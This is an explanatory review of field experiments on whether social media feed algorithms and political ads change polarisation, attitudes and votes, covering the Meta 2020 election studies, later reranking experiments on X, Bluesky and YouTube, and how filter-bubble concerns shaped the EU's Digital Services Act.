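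The result that attracted the most attention was that leaving Facebook moved the average vote away from Trump. On a scale where a vote for Trump counted as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, the average fell by 0.026 (interval −0.046 to −0.005), equivalent to about 1.2 percentage points of the two-party vote in the sample. An effect of that size would matter in a close election, but the result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set. Participants' opinions of Trump also barely changed, which would lead one to expect a shift in votes of only about 0.008. The finding needs another test before anyone relies on it.

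A smaller experiment by some of the same economists had found that leaving Facebook for a month before the 2018 midterm elections reduced an index of political polarisation. Matthew Gentzkow, a lead author of both, suggested to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that people may already be so aware of politics during a presidential election that social media adds little. Cunningham instead attributes the difference to the 2018 index, which included a question about how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. Neither experiment found a significant effect on affective polarisation itself, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

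### Removing the ads

*Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the final version of the ad study, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, in September 2025. The researchers replaced participants' political ads with other ads for six weeks. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing the political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, participation or turnout.

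The ads' audience and content help explain why. Campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a campaign aimed at undecided voters could do.

The study also shows that ads with no detectable effect on society could still have an effect that matters to a campaign. The ads cost only about $25 per thousand views, and the confidence intervals include effects as large as 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with about six implied by an earlier study of television ads. Allcott and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the ads were a good investment for the parties.

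### What the null results rule out

Across the three feed experiments and the deactivation experiment, the intervals exclude a fall in affective polarisation of more than about 0.065 standard deviations. If the thermometer gap has the 30-degree standard deviation used as an example earlier, that is about 2 degrees. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so 0.065 is about three years' growth, although the comparison is rough because the surveys measured polarisation differently. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a chronological feed, or a break from Facebook, would noticeably reduce a typical user's affective polarisation within a few weeks.

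We can learn much less from the experiments about the total effect of social media. Cunningham argues that this total is probably 10 or 20 times what the experiments could detect, because they changed a small part of one person's information for a short time. An effect of 0.03 on an individual would then correspond to an effect of 0.3 to 0.6 on the whole country. At its average rate of growth, polarisation rose by about 0.3 between 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and 2020. On these figures, the experiments don't rule out that social media caused all of that growth.

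Cunningham nonetheless doubts, on evidence separate from the experiments, that social media caused most of the rise in American polarisation. Polarisation was rising long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet, and other countries with widespread social media show no consistent rise. These comparisons are only observational, but they cover decades and whole populations, which the experiments could not.

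The multiplier of 10 or 20 is a rough guess, but using one is sound because such experiments leave everyone else's feed unchanged. Even people with a chronological feed saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a new feed changes each person's attitude directly by *d*, and each person also picks up a fraction *s* of the average change among their friends. If only one person gets the new feed, the experiment measures *d*. If everyone gets it, the average change *x* must satisfy:

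x = d + s × x, so x = d / (1 − s)

If the direct effect is 0.03, the total is 0.06 when *s* is 0.5 and 0.15 when *s* is 0.8. None of the experiments measured *s*. Changes in what politicians and publishers post could make the total larger or smaller.

The feed experiments were also short. They ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and participants answered the post-election surveys about six to eight weeks and 11 to 13 weeks after the start, so the attitude scores reflect less than three months of exposure. Most participants had already used Facebook for years. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that if ranking had already shaped the views of people in the Meta studies, switching it off briefly might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed between newer and longer-term users, which is mild evidence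 against this, but they agree that their design can't capture effects that build up over years.

The timing also matters for the third link, because the deactivation period ended on election day, before most of the "Stop the Steal" campaign against the result, and the feed experiments ended two weeks before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Even if the experiments had run longer, an average across volunteers would be weak evidence about the few people who took part in the attack.

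### The emergency changes

Facebook also changed its normal feed while the researchers were using it as their control. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes to the ranking around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021.

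They mainly criticized the original study's finding that the normal feed showed people 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one did. (This is the same difference as the 69% rise above, but measured relative to the chronological feed.) Readers could take the finding to mean that Facebook's algorithm ordinarily protects people from misinformation, when part of the protection may have been temporary.

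To estimate roughly how large that part could be, suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, applied throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the normal feed (2.6 / 0.76), compared with 4.4% of the chronological one. The normal feed would still have had less such content than the chronological feed, but 22% less instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also used a different definition of untrustworthy content and acknowledge that events around the election could have affected their estimate.

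Guess's team replied that the changes limit how far the findings generalise, but not their validity. That is correct for the experiment itself, because random assignment still gave a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the feed Facebook was running in those months. The team had also warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might give different results. But most people who cite the study want to know about Facebook's ordinary ranking, so for them the loss of generality is serious.

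The dispute affects the findings on attitudes less directly. If the emergency measures made the normal feed milder, replacing it may have had less effect than it would in an ordinary year. The same problem applies to all three feed experiments, since they ran over the same months. It probably matters less for the deactivation experiment, which ended on election day, though the public does not know when Meta made most of the changes. More broadly, Bagchi and colleagues note that researchers register their plans in advance but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed while the study ran, though they do not claim that Meta did so.

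### "Independence by permission"

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He attended about 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing the work and conducted 41 interviews. In an article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the collaboration was not a model for others, because it was "independence by permission". *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with him about what he meant.

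First, Meta influenced what the academics could test. Some of them wanted to invent new kinds of feed that might reduce polarisation. Meta did not agree to designs that needed new engineering, so the project could only remove, demote or reorder what Facebook already had. The null results therefore don't rule out that a redesigned feed would help.

The second was access to data. The academics could check code and watch analyses run on a shared screen, but they never had individual users' raw records on their own computers. For one of the *Science* papers, the lead researchers asked for network data, showing who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers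 would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. But several of the academics told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested.

Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. There was also an innocent reason: experiments are quicker to analyse and top journals like them. The public therefore first heard about a set of null results, and much of the other work came later or has been slow to appear. Meta had announced 16 papers. Iyer's list from May 2025 has six, including a study of how information spread on Facebook, and the ad study came out after that list.

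None of this gives much reason to suspect that the published numbers are wrong. The analysis plans were public, academics checked the code, and Meta could not suppress an unwelcome result. Outsiders can also apply to reanalyse the data, which the researchers deposited at the University of Michigan with users' identities removed. The bigger concern is that a company can influence what the public learns by choosing which questions researchers may ask and which answers come out first, even if every answer is accurate.

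### How Meta, the journals and the press presented the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) when the first four papers appeared in July 2023. He wrote that the papers added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes this claim hard to dispute, since few critics think Facebook is the only cause. Clegg also credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence", a stronger claim than Wagner was willing to make.

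Wagner told Hendrix that parts of the statement went beyond what the papers showed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some of the project's researchers and officials at *Science* also disagreed with Clegg's reading. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

Stroud and Tucker were more careful in the University of Texas at Austin release. They said changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, and that they did not know why. The period might have been too short, the platforms might have been around for too long, or people might have had too many other sources of information.

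Press coverage varied, and some of it introduced errors. Wagner recalled headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for the state of politics. In the like-minded experiment, about half of the participants saw less content from their own side, and the cut in that content was about a third, but Michigan Public reported that about 30% of participants saw less. When the deactivation study came out the following year, Nieman Lab's *People who got off Facebook for 6 pivotal weeks in 2020* (2024) reported in its headline that they "may have been less likely to vote for Trump", although that result had missed the researchers' own threshold and the findings on polarisation were much firmer.

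The papers made these misreadings easier. Cunningham noted that the first experiments' abstracts reported "no measurable effects", or something similar, without stating how large an effect they had ruled out. One paper called the effects it could detect "small" without explaining why 0.032 standard deviations should count as small. It also said it could rule out effects smaller than those in earlier research, but the 2018 deactivation study it cited had found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

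## What have later experiments found?

The Meta experiments found no significant effect on polarisation, but they tested only changes Meta would agree to. Researchers have since learned to alter feeds without a platform's help, with more mixed results. Demoting hostile posts or promoting constructive ones slightly reduced affective polarisation in two experiments. In a third, X's own algorithm moved some users' policy opinions to the right without changing how they felt about the parties. Experiments on YouTube recommendations found no effect on attitudes.

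Exposure can therefore change attitudes, which the 2020 studies had left in doubt. But the effects are small, and most seem to come from hostile or politically slanted content rather than the narrowing that Pariser described.

### Reordering a feed without the platform

Researchers can reorder a social media feed without the platform's agreement, because the feed passes through the user's browser, where a browser extension (a small program that the user installs) can change it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts sent by the platform's server and forwards it to the researchers' server. There, a language model or a simpler classifier scores each post, for instance for hostility, and the server returns the posts in a new order for the browser to display. The participant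 sees what looks like an ordinary feed.

This detour adds a delay of a second or more, so researchers also send the control group's posts through it. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of the delay for the effect of changing the feed.

The extension can demote posts more easily than it can promote them, because it receives only posts the platform has already selected. If X sends mostly high-engagement posts, calmer ones may never reach the browser, and researchers have to bring them in from elsewhere. The method also doesn't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Like the Meta experiments, it doesn't capture effects that spread from one user to another.

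### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version published in *Science*, 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

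The team recruited American X users in July and August 2024 and ran two parallel experiments, which 1,256 people completed. In the first (727 people), the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so this group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second (529 people), it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Both treatments lasted seven days.

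The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result is only just significant, but if hostile posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both produce results this far from zero in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 tries. That calculation doesn't cover errors common to both experiments, such as participants guessing the purpose and answering to please the researchers, although about three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no change in their experience of X.

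Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could differ a good deal, or the added posts may have affected people more strongly than the ones the extension removed. Either way, we can't work out from these results how much attitudes change per hostile post.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings towards the other party lasted at least a day longer, but nobody measured it after that.

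The sample also made the study more likely to find an effect. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, and asked them to use X every day on a computer. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert warned that the heated campaign had probably made people more sensitive as well.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

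Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
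- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative view.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

The main analysis pooled all five algorithms and compared them with the platforms' normal ranking. An index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's thermometer ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The estimates for all five algorithms showed a reduction in polarisation, but only two were significant separately: the one that also demoted outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044).

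Most of the other outcomes did not change detectably. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Trust in other people rose slightly. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-defying posts. They spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X.

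A result just under the 5% threshold calls for some caution when researchers have planned ten main outcomes. The results for the five algorithms agree with one another and with the earlier X experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The experiment also lost most of its participants:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
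| Kept the extension for at least a week (the sample analysed) | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January 2025 | 3,739 |

Only 22% of those who installed the extension answered the last survey. People left the treatment and control groups at similar rates, and those who left resembled those who stayed on the traits the researchers measured. This makes it less likely that dropouts created the effect. But we can't infer from this how the algorithms would affect people who delete such an extension within days. The sample also already leaned Democratic (62%) and overrepresented people who use social media on a computer.

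The experiment ran for six months, but the attitude results cover a shorter period. The first two algorithms started in early September 2024 and the others about a month later, so people had used the new rankings for roughly three to four and a half months when they took the final survey. That is far longer than the week in the earlier X experiment and suggests that the effect does not depend on novelty.

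### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Neither of these experiments tested an algorithm that a platform uses. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own algorithm without the company's cooperation by paying users to change a setting. X lets people choose between "For you", its algorithmic feed, and "Following", which was chronological at the time. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

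Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Randomly assigning them to a feed therefore separately tested the effects of switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, in line with the Meta result. Switching it on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither switch changed an index that combined partisanship and affective polarisation.

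The estimates are far enough apart to show that switching off didn't simply reverse the effect of switching on, which one significant result and one null result wouldn't prove by themselves. A full reversal would have moved opinions by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.04 inferred from its p-value.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists (27% of the feed against 22%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% against 27%). It increased liberal content slightly and conservative content by more. People who switched to it then became more likely to follow conservative activists. When someone later switches the algorithm off, they still follow those accounts, so the accounts' posts continue to appear in the chronological feed.

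To check this, the researchers looked at what each participant's chronological feed would contain after the seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who didn't. Among people who had started on the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference.

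The raw figures also fit this account. Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout, 33% did not have a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed and 41% of those who had used it all along. Seven weeks seems to have been enough for new users to match established ones on this question.

The main weakness is that the "on" result comes from 1,206 people who had deliberately rejected X's default. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more. Reweighting the sample for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't adjust for traits the researchers didn't measure. For example, people who like to control what they see might react differently to a feed that someone else controls. We therefore know that the algorithm changed the opinions of people who had opted out of it, but we can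 only infer that it once did the same to the majority, who never opted out. The evidence on followed accounts is also more limited than the evidence on opinions, because only 556 of the 1,206 supplied usable data on whom they followed.

Another experiment makes the mechanism more plausible. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Those who could earn money from quizzes about the creators watched 11 to 15 videos from each. Their policy views ended up about 0.1 standard deviations further left than those of people with the same incentive to follow non-political creators. Part of that difference came from the non-political group moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues suggest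 that the quizzes led this group to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular there. Both experiments indicate that a few newly followed accounts can shift opinions, although in this one the researchers chose the accounts and gave people a financial incentive to watch them.

The rightward shift on X is evidence of a partisan tilt rather than a filter bubble, since the algorithm gave more conservative content to Democrats as well as Republicans. The shift does not necessarily mean that issue polarisation rose, because if everyone moves the same distance to the right, the two sides stay as far apart as before. The effect seemed stronger among Republicans and independents, which would widen the gap, but the sample was too small to establish this.

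It also doesn't show that X set out to favour conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which happened to be conservative content in that time and place. If so, the same design could push opinion the other way in another country.

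### Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking rather than rearrange what a company has chosen. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American partisans used a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or one that Brady's team designed to reduce the influence of extreme users.

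After the election, people with the engagement feed saw nearly 80% more moral outrage than those with the chronological feed. They also came to think that people in their network disliked the other side more, by about 4.5 points according to a summary of the team's paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Participants' own political hostility rose only slightly and not significantly, and their positions on issues did not become detectably more extreme.

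According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), people who saw more toxic posts thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because toxic posts attract visible objections. (A quotation in the university's release gives the opposite finding.) Brady's team had expected these people to think others found such posts acceptable. The redesigned feed reduced outrage and toxicity but did not significantly change how hostile its users thought others were. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a politically mixed platform.

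### YouTube and short artificial feeds

Research on YouTube tests Pariser's original claim more directly because it varies how one-sided the recommendations are. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others only two did. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to a series of videos that either grew more extreme or did not.

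The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their policy views or their feelings towards the other party. The first video did affect the views of moderates, so the surveys could detect some changes. But a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a few susceptible people.

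*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test on the real site. A browser extension played videos from reliable, balanced news channels in a hidden tab, so that YouTube's software would treat the user as someone who liked news. The extension recorded the browsing of 2,142 participants for a month, including two weeks of treatment. The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news from a wider range of viewpoints, and people watched it. A banner reminding users of the benefits of news had no effect. The recommendations influenced what people saw, as the first link requires, but affective polarisation and the other attitudes in the survey did not change.

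One laboratory-style study, by contrast, provides direct evidence that one-sided selection of posts can polarise people. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026) reports that 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read three short posts on each and then stated their beliefs again. Posts with approval from the participant's own side led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other selection. Posts with approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases. However, participants answered immediately after reading, with nothing else competing for their attention.

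### The effects side by side

The table covers the main field experiments and the YouTube copy ("SD" means standard deviation).

| Change | Participants | Time before final survey | Affective polarisation | Other attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | 7 days | Other party 2.11 degrees warmer | Anger and sadness fell only while scrolling |
| More hostile posts on X | 529 | 7 days | Other party 2.48 degrees colder | Anger and sadness rose only while scrolling |
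| Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | About 3 to 4.5 months | Down 0.027 SD; gap 1.5 degrees smaller | No significant effect on support for violence or empathy |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No significant effect | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Engagement ranking on Bluesky | 2,000 across three feeds | 8 weeks | No significant effect on own hostility | Others seemed more hostile |
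| Slanted recommendations on a YouTube copy | 8,883 across four experiments | 15 to 30 minutes | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| More balanced news on YouTube | 2,142 | About a month, 2 weeks of it treated | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The thermometer figures are not quite comparable. The first two rows measure only feelings towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees in the third also includes people cooling towards their own party.

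### "Three years of polarisation"

Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equivalent to about three years of change in affective polarisation, and Stray and colleagues describe theirs as about two and a half. Both divide the effect by the average yearly rise in the United States:

years = effect in degrees ÷ average rise in degrees per year

For the five new rankings, that is 2.5 years (1.5 / 0.6). The "three years" for the X experiment implies a rise of about 0.7 degrees a year (2.11 / 0.7 = 3.0).

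The arithmetic is correct, but the result sounds large because the yearly rise is so small. If polarisation had grown by only 0.1 degrees a year, the same 1.5-degree change in feelings would be "fifteen years of polarisation". At 0.6 degrees a year, the total rise over four decades is 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is about 6% of it.

The estimate in years also depends on the choice of units. At the growth rate of 0.021 standard deviations a year that Cunningham applied to the Meta results, the 0.027 fall in the polarisation index equals 1.3 years, about half the published figure. This comparison is only approximate because the two indexes differ. Converting the effect to years also hides the uncertainty. At 0.7 degrees a year, the interval for the effect of fewer hostile posts runs from about two and a half months to nearly six years.

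The evidence also does not support reading "three years in one week" as a rate, with a month undoing a decade. The experiment that lasted for months had a smaller effect than the one that lasted a week, although the two changed feeds in different ways. Nor does the phrase show what caused the original rise in polarisation, since a treatment can offset three years of growth even if social media contributed nothing to it.

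The comparison is still useful because it relates the effect to a national trend that many people consider serious. It also shows that "no measurable effect" in 2023 and "three years of polarisation" in 2025 may describe effects of similar size, since the Meta experiments could not rule out a fall equal to about three years' growth.

### The second and third links

There is now stronger evidence for a general form of the second link, that some changes in exposure change attitudes. The evidence is best for hostile content, which one experiment on X increased and another reduced, with opposite effects on attitudes. For political slant, it comes from a minority of X's users and from people who were paid to follow particular creators. There is less support for the version the filter-bubble argument needs, in which attitudes harden because people see too little from the other side. The Meta and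 YouTube experiments that made exposure more or less one-sided found no detectable effect on polarisation, though the short laboratory study found one. Two older experiments that showed people more from the other side had conflicting results. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarisation slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. Piccardi and colleagues cite Bail and colleagues' *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), which found that polarisation increased.

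As with the Meta experiments, changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect than changing a few people's. Stray and colleagues expect it would, but nobody has measured this. The X result also matters for laws that rely on an off switch, because if algorithms affect people by changing whom they follow, switching the algorithms off later may not undo the effect.

The evidence on the third link has changed less. The largest of the new experiments reduced dislike between the parties without detectably reducing support for partisan violence, and researchers disagree about whether such dislike weakens support for democracy. The evidence of a wider effect is better for opinions and votes. Chmel and colleagues found that people given incentives to follow openly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, although turnout and other political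 participation did not change. A shift of that size across a large audience could decide a close election, but persuading voters is a different harm from driving them apart.

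## How did the claims enter law?

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China all took up the worry about filter bubbles. An American bill was named after filter bubbles and a Chinese campaign made them one of its targets, but less of the legal text is based on this worry than the public debate would suggest. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is based mainly on the single market, users' rights and a broad duty to look for risks. The officials who prepared it called the evidence for filter bubbles "debated". The American bill was about manipulation through personal data, and it got furthest as part of a package to protect children.

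The EU grew more confident in one claim as the claim became law. In 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, thought the evidence that microtargeted political ads change votes was inconclusive, but the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising treats voter manipulation as a known effect.

### The case for the Digital Services Act

European officials had heard the filter bubble claim well before the DSA. In 2013, an expert group advising the Commission on media freedom warned that filtering would tend to create insulated communities and could harm democracy. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues quoted this warning in their sceptical 2016 review.

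The Commission published its proposal for the DSA in December 2020, together with an impact assessment in which staff analysed the problem and the options for dealing with it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2020) identifies three problems: harms from online services, weak supervision, and national laws that increasingly conflicted. The discussion of harms mentions filter bubbles in only one sentence, where the Commission wrote that there was "debated evidence" that social networks create them. The footnote cites only a forthcoming research synthesis by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and Laura Smillie of the Commission's research service. The chapter that defines the problems does not mention polarisation.

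The European Commission was careful about Pariser's theory but much less careful about amplification, the claim that ranking spreads harmful material further than it would otherwise go. It wrote that studies had shown algorithms giving priority to disinformation, and cited two reports by Avaaz, a campaign group. Its source on conspiracy theories on YouTube was an article in Vice. It also predicted that the effects of systems that amplify information "can only grow stronger", with severe consequences for individual rights, democratic participation and media pluralism. Its evidence did not justify such a firm forecast.

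One of the Commission's main arguments was that people outside the companies knew too little about recommender systems (software that selects or ranks items, including feed algorithms). Users did not know how these systems chose what they saw, and researchers depended on companies to cooperate. Outsiders could run their own tests, but these took a lot of work, sometimes broke a platform's terms of service, and could not track how the software and its users changed each other over time. The Commission proposed data access for researchers, yearly risk assessments and independent audits.

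A rule that gives researchers access to data is evidence-seeking, meaning that its main effect is to produce information. A legislator can support such a rule without believing that filter bubbles exist, as long as they think the question matters and the companies hold the data needed to answer it.

The EU's treaties also limited the reasons the Commission could rely on. It based the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the single market, so the general objective was the proper functioning of that market. The Commission estimated that common rules would raise cross-border digital trade by 1% to 1.8%, or €8.6 billion to €15.5 billion. It had no comparable figure for the social benefits. In the draft's table of benefits, the entry for safer services and lower systemic risk reads "Quantitative estimates imprecise".

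The European Commission compared three packages:

- The lightest set common procedures for reporting and removing illegal content.
- The middle one added information for users about advertising, and legal protection for platforms that look for illegal content voluntarily.
- The strongest added duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population.

Only the strongest package included audits, risk assessments and data access, and the Commission expected it to cover about 20 platforms. The Commission scored the packages with plus signs, giving the strongest three for online safety and three for freedom of expression. These scores rank the packages against each other but don't estimate how much harm any of them would prevent.

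The Commission also rejected some stronger measures. It decided against detailed rules on content that is legal but potentially harmful to some audiences, and kept the ban on requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. In its public consultation, 72% of those who answered the relevant question considered both audits and risk assessments essential, particularly against disinformation. Digital rights associations wanted users to be able to opt out of microtargeting and algorithmically selected feeds. This request for user control would make sense even if personalised feeds were no narrower than others.

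### What the scrutiny board checked

Before the European Commission publishes an impact assessment, its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews a draft. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020) was "positive with reservations". The board found "significant shortcomings": the options were incomplete, the analysis of compliance costs was insufficient, and the draft did not clearly present the evidence for the preferred option. It asked the staff to explain their scoring system and to define what they meant by calling large platforms "public spaces".

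These criticisms are serious, but they concern the choice between options and the cost of each. The board did not mention filter bubbles or ask whether recommender systems have the social effects that the draft attributed to them, so its approval is not evidence that anyone had tested those claims. The criticisms do show that, a month before the proposal came out, the Commission's own reviewers thought the link between the evidence and the remedy needed more work.

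### What the Digital Services Act requires

According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), the aim of the adopted law, set out in Article 1, is to help the single market work through common rules for a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights. In the final text from the Council of the European Union, neither "filter bubble" nor "polarisation" appears in the recitals (the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons) or articles on recommender systems, systemic risk and data access.

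Article 27, on transparency, requires platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways to order its content, users must be able to switch between them easily. The recital behind this article states that recommender systems help people find information and also play a role in spreading some messages very widely. It concludes that users should understand and be able to influence what they see. This argument is based on autonomy and doesn't depend on any of the four links in the filter-bubble argument.

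Article 38 comes closest to addressing Pariser's complaint. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests or behaviour. A chronological feed can meet this requirement, as can a list of the day's most popular posts that is the same for everyone. The article does not require the alternative to be more varied or include opposing views. The recital presents the alternative as a choice for users, next to a passage on discrimination and sensitive personal data.

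The political history of Article 38 also suggests that choice and privacy were motives for it. In May 2020, seven months before the Commission's proposal, Geese and Kolaja (2020) asked for users to have a choice over recommendation systems. They made the request in *Digital Services Act*, a set of amendments to a draft European Parliament resolution, and gave accountability and transparency as their reasons. In another amendment they wrote that profiling combined with targeted ads "undermines the democratic society", and also that it gave dominant companies an unfair advantage over competitors. In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy adviser, recommended that recommender systems should not use profiling by default. The legislators chose a weaker rule that lets profiling remain the default as long as an alternative exists.

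Articles 34 and 35 give the filter bubble claim more room. At least once a year, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, and then take reasonable measures against them. The law puts these risks in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
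- harm to public health, minors and people's physical or mental well-being, and gender-based violence

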